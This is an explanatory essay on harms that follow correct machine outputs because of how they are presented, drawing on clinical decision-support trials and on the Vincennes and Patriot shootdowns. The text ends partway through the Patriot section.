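# When the AI is right and the outcome is wrong: failures caused by the interface

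## How a correct output can still lead to harm

Many computer systems give advice, such as marking a suspicious patch of tissue or estimating a risk, and leave the decision to a person. That person can make the wrong decision even when the advice is right. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, while an AI system laid a heat map over tissue that looked cancerous or close to it. In 16% of the assisted judgements, the system gave the answer that pathologists had confirmed, but the doctor gave the other one. In interviews afterwards, the doctors often could not give a reason for not following the advice, except that it "did not feel right".

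An *interface* is everything between a system's output and the person who acts on it, including screens, alerts, wording, ordering, menus and controls. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a broader definition for medical devices, which covers every point of interaction, including the device's size and shape. An output is *correct* when it matches the facts or, if it is a probability, when it matches how often the event really happens. Correctness is judged before anyone reads the output, so a later misreading does not make it incorrect. An *interface-induced failure* is harm that follows a correct output and that a different presentation of the same output would probably have prevented.

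By that definition, the endoscopy result is only a possible example of a failure caused by the interface. Roser and colleagues did not vary the display, so the doctors might have rejected the same advice in any form. The doctors were also watching recordings, so no patient was at risk.

### The fixed-output test

We can test whether presentation is to blame for a harm by keeping the output the same, changing only how it appears, and asking whether people would then probably have avoided the harm. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly this experiment in the neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center. When a patient checked in, a statistical model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. At 596 visits the estimate was 2% or more, and the records software randomly chose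 one of two displays. In the first, a pop-up opened on the clinician's screen and prompted a face-to-face assessment. In the second, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient's summary panel, and the same pop-up opened only if the clinician moved the cursor over them. Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 42% of visits with the first display and 4% with the second.

The model, the threshold and the text of the pop-up were the same in both groups, so the difference in what clinicians did came from the interface. It is harder to say which part of the interface caused it, because the second display both put the message one step away and avoided interrupting the clinician. The trial did not show that this difference harmed patients, as neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts over the following 30 days.

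Other comparisons of displays do not hold the AI's output constant. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, most of them with advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above colleagues without AI and 7.2 above those who saw a bare diagnosis. But each format came from a different prompt, and the prompts changed the answers as well as their presentation. GPT-4 was right on 75% of cases when it gave a bare diagnosis and on 80% when it reasoned step by step. On the cases where its correctness was the same in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. A regression that adjusted for correctness still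 favoured step-by-step reasoning, so the format probably has some effect, but it's unclear how much of the 7.2-point difference it explains.

Investigators cannot run such an experiment on an accident. They can only reconstruct what the screen showed and judge whether another layout would have changed the decision, which is why the definition of an interface-induced failure includes the word "probably".

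### Where the information is lost

Between a system that could give the right answer and a person who acts on it, the answer can go missing at six points.

1. The user gives the system too little to work with, as many people did in an Oxford trial of medical chatbots. Strictly speaking no correct output exists in this case, although the same system would have produced one from a fuller description.
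2. The system has the information and does not show it, or shows it on a screen that nobody opens. The Vanderbilt pop-up behind its icon is of this kind.
3. The screen shows the information and the person does not notice it, often because other messages compete for attention.
4. The person notices it and misreads or misreports it, as the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes did in 1988 with altitude data that their Aegis combat system had right.
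5. The person reads it correctly and does not believe it, like the endoscopists.
6. The person believes it and does not act. At Vanderbilt, clinicians who saw the pop-up at once chose to assess 121 times, but the notes contain an assessment for only 63 of those visits. Some of them may have asked the questions without writing anything down.

*Menu depth* is the number of steps between a piece of information and the screen where the person makes the decision; the two Vanderbilt displays had depths of zero and one. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be true. When the event is rare, this share is low even for a good model. The average predicted risk among the Vanderbilt patients was a little over 3%, so by the model's own estimates about 97 of every 100 alerts concerned someone who would not attempt suicide in the next month. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in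 attention to warnings when most of them need no action. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) name it among the reasons why advice built into hospital software often achieves less than it could, and suggest that messages that do not interrupt may cause less of it. Designers still face a difficult choice, because the noninterruptive version at Vanderbilt went almost unused.

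A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives a thousand patients a 3% risk, about thirty of them should have the event. In the Vanderbilt trial, the predicted risks for 561 patients add up to roughly 19 suicide attempts within 30 days, but the researchers found none. They searched diagnostic codes and medical records, so they may have missed attempts that other hospitals treated or that nobody reported. Even so, the trial is only weak evidence that the probabilities were correct in those clinics, though it is good evidence about presentation.

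### The arithmetic of advice

How much a good system helps depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *f* the chance that the user decides rightly when the system is right, and *o* the same chance when the system is wrong. Then

P(right decision) = a·f + (1 − a)·o

The formula restates an identity from *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025), in which final accuracy equals the share of cases where people follow correct advice plus the share where they override wrong advice.

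Take a system that is right 90% of the time. Its users decide rightly in 60% of the cases where it is right and in 30% of the cases where it is wrong. The sum is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.54 + 0.03 = 0.57. A person who is right 65% of the time alone would do better without it. A better model hardly helps, either. With a perfect one, and the same *f*, users would be right 60% of the time and still worse off than alone. Raising *f* from 0.6 to 0.7 would add nine points, three times as much as perfecting the model. (This supposes that *f* and *o* stay put while *a* changes. In practice people tend to lean harder on a system that has served them well.)

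*o* can be as low as 0.3 when a question has many possible answers, because a person can reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which, on questions where the model had low confidence, people who rejected its wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time.

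Measured values are usually better than those in the worked example, but users still tend to perform worse than the AI alone. The endoscopy row below is calculated from the published counts of decisions. The other two rows come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), in which 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1.

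| Case | a | f | o | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Endoscopy, Roser and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Car prices, plain advice, Mishra and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Car prices, fuller display, Mishra and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Without the AI, the endoscopists were right about 69% of the time. Using it raised their accuracy by nearly six points, but following it every time would have raised it by about sixteen. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that found an even smaller benefit. Doctors with access to a language model scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without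 it.

### Why more compliance is a poor remedy

Louder alerts, firmer wording or an extra click to refuse can make people follow more good advice, but users who cannot tell good advice from bad will also follow more of the bad. Suppose such a user follows a fixed share *c* of all advice. On a yes-or-no question, *f* then equals *c* and *o* equals 1 − *c*, so any rise in *f* lowers *o* by the same amount. If the system is right 90% of the time, raising *c* from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the share of right decisions from 0.58 to 0.82, but it cuts the share of the machine's errors that the user catches from 40% to 10%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that a user of this sort can never, on average, beat the machine alone. The average also hides the loss of the check that the person is there to provide, which matters most when one of the machine's rare errors does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

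The two car-price rows come close to this pattern. The fuller display showed separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, each with an explanation, beside the overall advice. People made more right decisions with it, but *o* fell nearly nine tenths as much as *f* rose, about what one would expect if they had simply agreed with the advice more often. Chance could explain most of the individual differences on wrong advice, but not the effect of adding the separate verdicts, which lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%.

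*Appropriate reliance* means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It requires both a high *f* and a high *o*, so the user must be able to tell the two kinds of case apart. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it and found no agreed measure. They maintain, however, that a user who accepts everything from an accurate system is only complying, even if the results look good. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell the cases apart. Only better information, or a better presentation of it, reduces the second loss.

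*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they follow its wrong directions. In the formula, automation bias is a low *o*. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment that shows how low *o* can go. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, against 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced readers, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%. The suggestions were staged and a 30% error rate is high,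 so these figures do not carry over to a working clinic.

A display can sometimes raise *f* and leave *o* unchanged. In a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) hid different parts of a fact-checking assistant's output from different groups of people. On sentences where the assistant had low confidence, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts were 86% correct when it was right, against 71.3% for people without help, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were 79.3% correct when it was right and did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong. This is probably because readers can check a quotation, which may be sound even when the verdict drawn from it is wrong. When the researchers later tested people from the same pool, who were by then more practised,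 the quotations no longer helped and the fullest display made people less accurate than working alone. A designer who has measured *f* and *o* once therefore can't assume they will stay the same for different people, with a different display or at a later time.

### What counts as correct

All of this assumes that someone knows which outputs were correct. For the endoscopy videos, pathologists had examined the tissue. For the used cars, "correct" meant that the advice agreed with three automotive experts, which is a weaker standard. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that requests for personal and moral advice may have no single right answer.

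Even with a firm standard for correctness, an output can be true but incomplete. "Reasonable price" may be the right verdict on a car even if its photographs and mileage pointed to different verdicts, but a buyer who sees only the verdict never learns of the conflict. Whether the output counts as correct depends on what you think it was supposed to tell the buyer. Showing the conflict may not help, since Mishra and colleagues found that people who could see it decided much as before.

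An output that is right on average can also be wrong for a particular case. A 3% risk may be accurate for a group of patients without showing which three in a hundred are in danger. A clinician who knows the patient may have good reason to disregard the alert. Vanderbilt clinicians typed 40 comments into the system, and in four of them they objected that the alert did not suit the patient.

Some systems reach the right answer for the wrong reason. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If a user noticed the snow and rejected a correct label, the formula would count that as a loss to *f*, even though the user was right to distrust the classifier.

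## USS Vincennes, 1988: correct altitude data, misreported altitude

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, recorded the aircraft's altitude second by second, and the tapes show a steady climb from the runway until the missiles hit. But shortly before firing, the captain, Will Rogers, heard a report that the aircraft was descending towards his ship.

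Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and the endorsements of two superiors, who disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty's team compared the tapes with the crew's testimony. Sailors on the American frigate USS Sides also remembered a climb, so the finding that the aircraft was climbing does not depend on the Vincennes's equipment alone.

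### From take-off to launch

The Vincennes was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off. The gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter that morning, and the ship had gone after them. The US Navy's official historian, Cox (2018), writes in *The Fog of War* that the ship crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders. Intelligence had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared.

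At 10:17 local time the ship's radar picked up an aircraft over the runway, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. Under standing instructions, the crew classed every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". A sailor checked the schedule of civilian flights but did not find the flight. According to Cox, this was partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones and the flight had left 27 minutes late.

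About three minutes after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification reported a military transponder code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The report spread over the internal voice circuits. The Vincennes told its headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the plane turned away, and headquarters agreed on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. One officer stood up and told Rogers that this might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew broadcast repeated warnings on two distress frequencies and got no answer. Meanwhile one of the ship's two main guns jammed. To bring the other to bear, the ship turned hard at 30 knots, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the officers ran the fight.

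Rogers held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away and had reached 10,000 feet, because nobody had detected the radar emissions that would have helped to confirm it was a fighter. The Fogarty report finds that he received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who called out updates whenever the circuit was free, began reporting that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, when the aircraft was at about 12,400 feet. The missiles hit it 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet and 8 miles from the ship.

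### What the screens showed

Rogers and his senior officers faced four flat screens, each 42 inches square, which showed the area from above. Every aircraft and ship appeared as a symbol with a line for its speed and direction, and the officers could also see how the crew had classified it. The screens could not show altitude in real time, and they did not mark whether a contact was climbing or descending.

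Operators could label a symbol with up to 24 typed characters. Soon after the transponder report, one of them labelled the airliner an F-14. From then on the shared screens showed the crew's mistaken identification but not the aircraft's altitude, which the system had measured correctly.

Each operator's console had a small text display, the character read-out, which gave figures for the selected contact, including its course, speed, bearing, range and altitude. It showed only the current altitude, so an operator had to compare readings over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. To see the altitude, the commanders had to select the aircraft and look away from the large screen.

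Rogers kept his own display focused on the gunboats and left the read-outs to operators who he said were better trained to use them. His adviser on air warfare had a read-out directly in front of him. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement that a quick look at it would have shown the aircraft climbing. The adviser testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the men making the reports and had no reason to doubt them.

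Some of the crew in the same room as Captain Rogers could see that the aircraft was climbing, but they were reading its altitude to the airliner, not to him. Tape recordings of their radio warnings, which quoted the aircraft's course, speed and altitude, give 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000 and 10,000. They sent the last of these less than two minutes before Rogers turned the key.

The controls also caused trouble. The anti-air warfare coordinator, an inexperienced officer who had learned the position on the job, pressed buttons in the wrong order and kept getting a message to select a weapon. Another operator pressed the button for missile radar guidance more than twenty times without effect, because the coordinator had not finished authorising it. Crist thought that putting an inexperienced man in this position had deprived the ship of a second check on the air reports. Struggling with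 the buttons probably left him even less attention for such a check, although the inquiry did not make that connection.

The large screen in front of the air-warfare adviser also showed the airway from Bandar Abbas as a single line, drawn slightly to the west of the true centre. The airway was 20 miles wide, and Flight 655 was well inside it, between three and four miles from the centre, but someone looking at the screen could not see this. Rogers later listed the aircraft's distance from the centreline among his reasons for suspicion, because other airliners had kept close to it. That reason came from experience and may have had nothing to do with the drawing.

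### The military code

The F-14 report probably came from a real signal from another aircraft. A transponder answers radio interrogations with a coded reply. Civilian and military aircraft both use a reply format called Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout, and the central Aegis record contains no other reply from it.

The identification operator had a separate indicator that showed replies from a limited area, its *range gate*. When he selected an aircraft, the gate moved to that aircraft's position, but he then had to move it by hand to follow the aircraft. According to the Fogarty report, he selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield, so a military aircraft on the ground there could have supplied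 the Mode II reply. A signal from that distance would not normally have reached the ship, but atmospheric conditions that day carried radio waves unusually far.

This explanation remains a reconstruction, because nobody identified the aircraft that sent the code. It fits the tapes and explains why the code appeared only briefly. After the F-14 report, the tactical information coordinator interrogated the airliner again and received only a Mode III reply. Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III, so the reply did not rule out a fighter, and the crew kept the F-14 identification.

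### Explanations for the reported descent

The false altitude is harder to explain than the false code. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, pairs 18 altitudes that crew members remembered with the altitudes on the tapes. Most of these pairs appear below.

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitudes crew members recalled (feet) |
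|---|---|---|
| 29 | 7,000 | 8,000; 8,000–9,000; 9,000 |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,800; 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000; 7,800 |
| 8 | 13,500 | 6,000–7,000 |

The early recollections are mostly a little too high and the late ones far too low. The Fogarty report attributes the change to *scenario fulfilment*, in which people who expect a certain course of events unconsciously make the evidence fit it. On this account, the coordinator believed that an F-14 was attacking and so perceived or reported the descent that an attack would involve. The report, drawing on the opinion of Navy medical experts, says only that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion "may have played a major role".

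The report also raises a simpler possibility, that the coordinator confused range with altitude or called out falling ranges that listeners took for altitudes. Range and altitude were both numbers on the read-out, and as the aircraft approached, its range fell while its altitude rose.

Some witnesses may have been remembering altitudes from after the missiles hit. A supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at a range of 6 miles, but the tapes show the aircraft falling through that altitude about 33 seconds after impact. Others who remembered 7,800 feet may also have watched the wreck fall and later placed the number a minute too early. That cannot explain the reports Rogers heard before he fired, but the possibility makes the agreement between witnesses less convincing.

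Dotterway supports another explanation, which she took from interviews with Rogers. American and allied ships shared their radar contacts over a data link, and each contact had a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. The Sides had reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting its operators to the change. This freed the number 4474, and another American ship, the USS Spruance, gave it to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A British ship then passed that contact into the Vincennes's system.

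Rogers says he asked at about 20 miles what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol, and the console returned the figures for the A-6, which was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots. Those figures were correct for the number typed. The Navy's inquiry did not give this explanation, but Cox, the Navy's historian, now also accepts it.

The tapes support part of this explanation. In the minute when the airliner came within 20 miles of the ship, a fire-control operator selected track number 4474 for five seconds. His console showed the A-6, which was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the aircraft they thought was attacking as flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385. Their expectations may have inflated the speeds they remembered, but both figures are within 3 knots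 of the A-6's speed.

Fogarty's team concluded that no mix-up of track numbers had occurred, but they found only that two aircraft had not shared the number 4131. Rogers's account concerns the reuse of 4474, which appears in the inquiry's own time line, so the finding does not refute that account.

The account has other weaknesses. The ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so the captain's question and the answer rest on memory. The time line also notes that 4474 dropped out of the system 40 seconds after the fire-control operator selected it. That puts its disappearance at about 10:23:40 at the latest, roughly when, by Fogarty's reckoning, the captain's information first went wrong. The A-6 could have started the belief in a descent, but it can hardly have been on the consoles during the final reports. (Several witnesses did place the first talk of a descent earlier, at 20 miles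 or beyond.)

Dotterway's statistics are weaker evidence of a second, descending aircraft than they seem. Among all 18 recollections, the correlation between time and altitude is −0.49. She then removed those that roughly matched the climb on the tapes, along with two that seemed out of place, and the correlation strengthened to −0.84. She read this as evidence of the second aircraft. But removing the points that show a climb tends to leave a descent, whatever caused the errors. One of the remaining points came from a man whose console had no altitude read-out and who had only heard that the aircraft had dropped "5-6000 ft". She plotted that drop as an altitude of 5,500 feet.

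More than one thing probably went wrong, though no surviving evidence settles the matter. The A-6's figures, or a confusion of range with altitude, could have led to a first false report, which men who already expected an attack could then have repeated without looking again.

### What the explanations imply about the displays

If the scenario fulfilment explanation is right, the operator misperceived a correct number on his console. An arrow or a plot of altitude over the last few minutes would have made the climb obvious and harder to misperceive. Someone convinced that he was under attack might still have misread it, but others in the room could have contradicted him. If the operator instead confused range with altitude, the remedy would be to separate the two figures more clearly and always name the quantity in spoken reports.

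If the track-number account is right, the operator read his console correctly and the fault lay in how the system handled track numbers. It had changed the number of a contact the crew was about to fire on without telling them, and allowed the old number to be reused for another aircraft. Better training in reading altitude would not have prevented this error. The system would have needed to announce the change or show prominently that the contact the operator had just called up was 110 miles away.

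Showing the aircraft's altitude beside its symbol on the large screen would have helped in either case. The crew could have read it without typing a number, and Rogers could have checked the spoken reports against it himself.

The medical evidence for scenario fulfilment is disputed. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a passage that Rogers attributed in his memoir to the Navy's medical team. According to the passage, expectation can distort perception, but it is "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced with the equipment, would all make the same error. Roberts supervised Dotterway's thesis, and Rogers had an obvious interest in the question, so neither is a neutral source. It is also unclear whether Fogarty relied on this team, because he signed his report on 28 July 1988 and, according to Roberts, the team finished examining the crew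 on 7 August.

The argument from implausibility would be stronger if the five had reached their conclusions separately. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that three others had supported the coordinator's belief but it wasn't clear they had done so independently. They shared voice circuits on which people were announcing a descent.

### Whether the altitude decided it

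Crowe called the misreading of altitude the most puzzling mistake, but he thought it unlikely to have determined Rogers's decision to fire. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. Even without the errors, Rogers faced an aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading straight for him and did not answer, and he had very little time. Crowe also judged that the false F-14 code was not critical, because without it the aircraft would still have been an "unidentified assumed hostile".

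Crist gave the altitude more weight. He thought Rogers made the correct decision on the facts he had, but that the last report, of an aircraft descending rapidly towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Some of Fogarty's opinions also support this view. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if the Aegis data had been his only source, and that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

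Rogers's behaviour at 20 miles gives Crist's view some support. He had permission to fire and had said he would, yet he waited. Between then and the launch, he heard false reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. But he was also running out of time, since the ship's missiles became less effective inside about 10 miles. The reports and the deadline came within the same half-minute, so it is impossible to tell from the record which led him to fire. Rogers testified that altitude was only one piece of information among many.

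Crowe's argument is more convincing for each error alone than for all of them together. If the range gate had followed the airliner and the large screen had shown its altitude, Rogers would have seen an unidentified aircraft sending only a Mode III code and climbing steadily along a civilian route. He might still have fired, since his orders warned that a suicide attacker could look exactly like that. Both changes together would have given him much stronger grounds to keep waiting, but it is uncertain whether they would probably have prevented the deaths, as the definition of an interface-induced failure requires.

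The USS Sides, about 18 miles away, offers the closest comparison. Its crew heard the Vincennes call the aircraft an F-14, but two of its sailors took it for a "Haj" flight, the crews' nickname for this Iranian airliner. They said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. In the Fogarty report, the Sides's captain, David Carlson, recalled judging the aircraft a "non-threat", partly because it would pass far from his ship and partly because it emitted no fighter radar signal. He noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and turned his attention elsewhere. Cox goes further and says Carlson concluded from the steady climb and lack of emissions that it was a civilian airliner.

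The right judgement was therefore possible with a simpler ship's equipment. That does not prove that the Vincennes's screens caused the wrong judgement, because the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the aircraft was not flying straight at it. According to Cox, Carlson kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its Aegis radar, had a better picture than he did. The Vincennes did have better radar, but Rogers understood the situation less accurately than Carlson did.

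### Proposed changes and the research that followed

Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design of the large screens to show altitude directly, and that it find a way to make the range gate follow the selected aircraft. After visiting a mock-up of the system, Crowe also wanted the screens to mark contacts as "ascending" or "descending". He asked for further work on the displays so that a captain could separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between screens. He also wanted the senior air-warfare officers to confirm or correct important reports, such as one of falling altitude, especially when the captain was close to firing.

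The Secretary of Defense approved the recommendations, with his subordinates' modifications, in August 1988. Neither Roberts nor Cox says which display changes the Navy then made. In 1992 Dotterway, who had also interviewed a former officer of another Aegis cruiser, wrote that a contact's detailed figures appeared on the consoles and not on the large screens. This suggests that some ships still lacked the change four years later, although her informants may have been describing the system as they had known it.

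The incident also led to a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Roberts traces its origin to October 1988, when five psychologists testified to Congress on behalf of the American Psychological Association. They had read the Fogarty report and its endorsements, and said that predictable failings of judgement under stress, compounded by complex technology, had "clearly contributed" to the shootdown. They asked for more research on such decisions, and Congress authorised it. Roberts objects that the psychologists treated Fogarty's "may have" as an established finding, without any new evidence about the crew.

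The programme studied display design as well as stress. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) presents a prototype display for commanders. The designers intended its six modules to give an accurate view of the situation with less mental work. One version included a window showing a contact's track profile and another comparing the contact's behaviour with norms. On the Vincennes, operators had to do both tasks from memory.

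## Patriot, 2003: displays that did not show the machine could be wrong

On the Vincennes, the computer measured the altitude correctly and the crew misreported it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer in the US Army's Patriot air defence system made errors of its own. In one case it classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, in another it tracked a missile that did not exist, and soldiers acted on both errors. Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. These losses serve as a contrast, because an interface-induced failure begins with a correct output. The crews' screens and training gave them little way to see that the computer was wrong.

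A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control van, where operators watch *tracks*, the computer's records of objects the radar has detected. A battalion headquarters directs several batteries. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, the batteries' job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general assignment to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

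### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets its criteria for a threat unless an operator stops it. If the operator is too confused, distracted or late to act, Patriot therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode as handing control to the computer. It also reproduces a ten-level scale of automation, on which the two modes roughly match levels five and six. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six the operator has a limited time to veto it.

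In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and his early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use that mode.

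That changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's Scud missiles flew too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army was very pleased with the results. Kahn and colleagues found that by 2002, official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet up. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

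The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. No reply came, and the crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. An aircraft descending towards an airfield could meet them, and the Tornado did. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

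The missing reply had a separate cause, which the board concluded was a fault in the Tornado's IFF, most likely a power failure. It also concluded that a reply in the encrypted format, Mode 4, would have prevented the misclassification. The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but some power failures might not show in the cockpit. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew could only have used it if they had known about the fault. The officer who reviewed the inquiry asked for a cockpit warning for every type of failure.

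The Patriot crew also lacked information. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted format that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 signal if its whole transponder had lost power. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

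"No reply" can mean that the aircraft is an enemy, that it is friendly but has a fault, or that the battery was not equipped to make the check. The symbol on the screen showed only the computer's conclusion. The Ministry of Defence's summary doesn't describe any display of how well the track fitted the criteria or which checks were missing. It also doesn't list the display as a contributory factor, so the evidence that it contributed is indirect.

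The board judged that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The classification was provisional, but the plain missile symbol did not show this. The crew also had no reason to wait, because the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

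How much a better display could have helped depends on how long the operators had. The board put it at about one minute. Hawley (2007) gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army report on how designers had taken account of Patriot's operators. He mentions that figure only in passing, without explaining it, so the board's is probably more reliable. An operator could have looked at the reasons for a classification in a minute, but probably not in ten seconds.

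US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Its pilot took the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile, causing no casualties. Meanwhile, Patriot's commanders had apparently decided to take a second look before any launch. Hawley writes in *Patriot Wars* that the batteries stayed in automatic mode with their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

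On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up the F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his aircraft carrier.

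The effect of "ready" depended on the mode:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing can fire | Fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Nothing can fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

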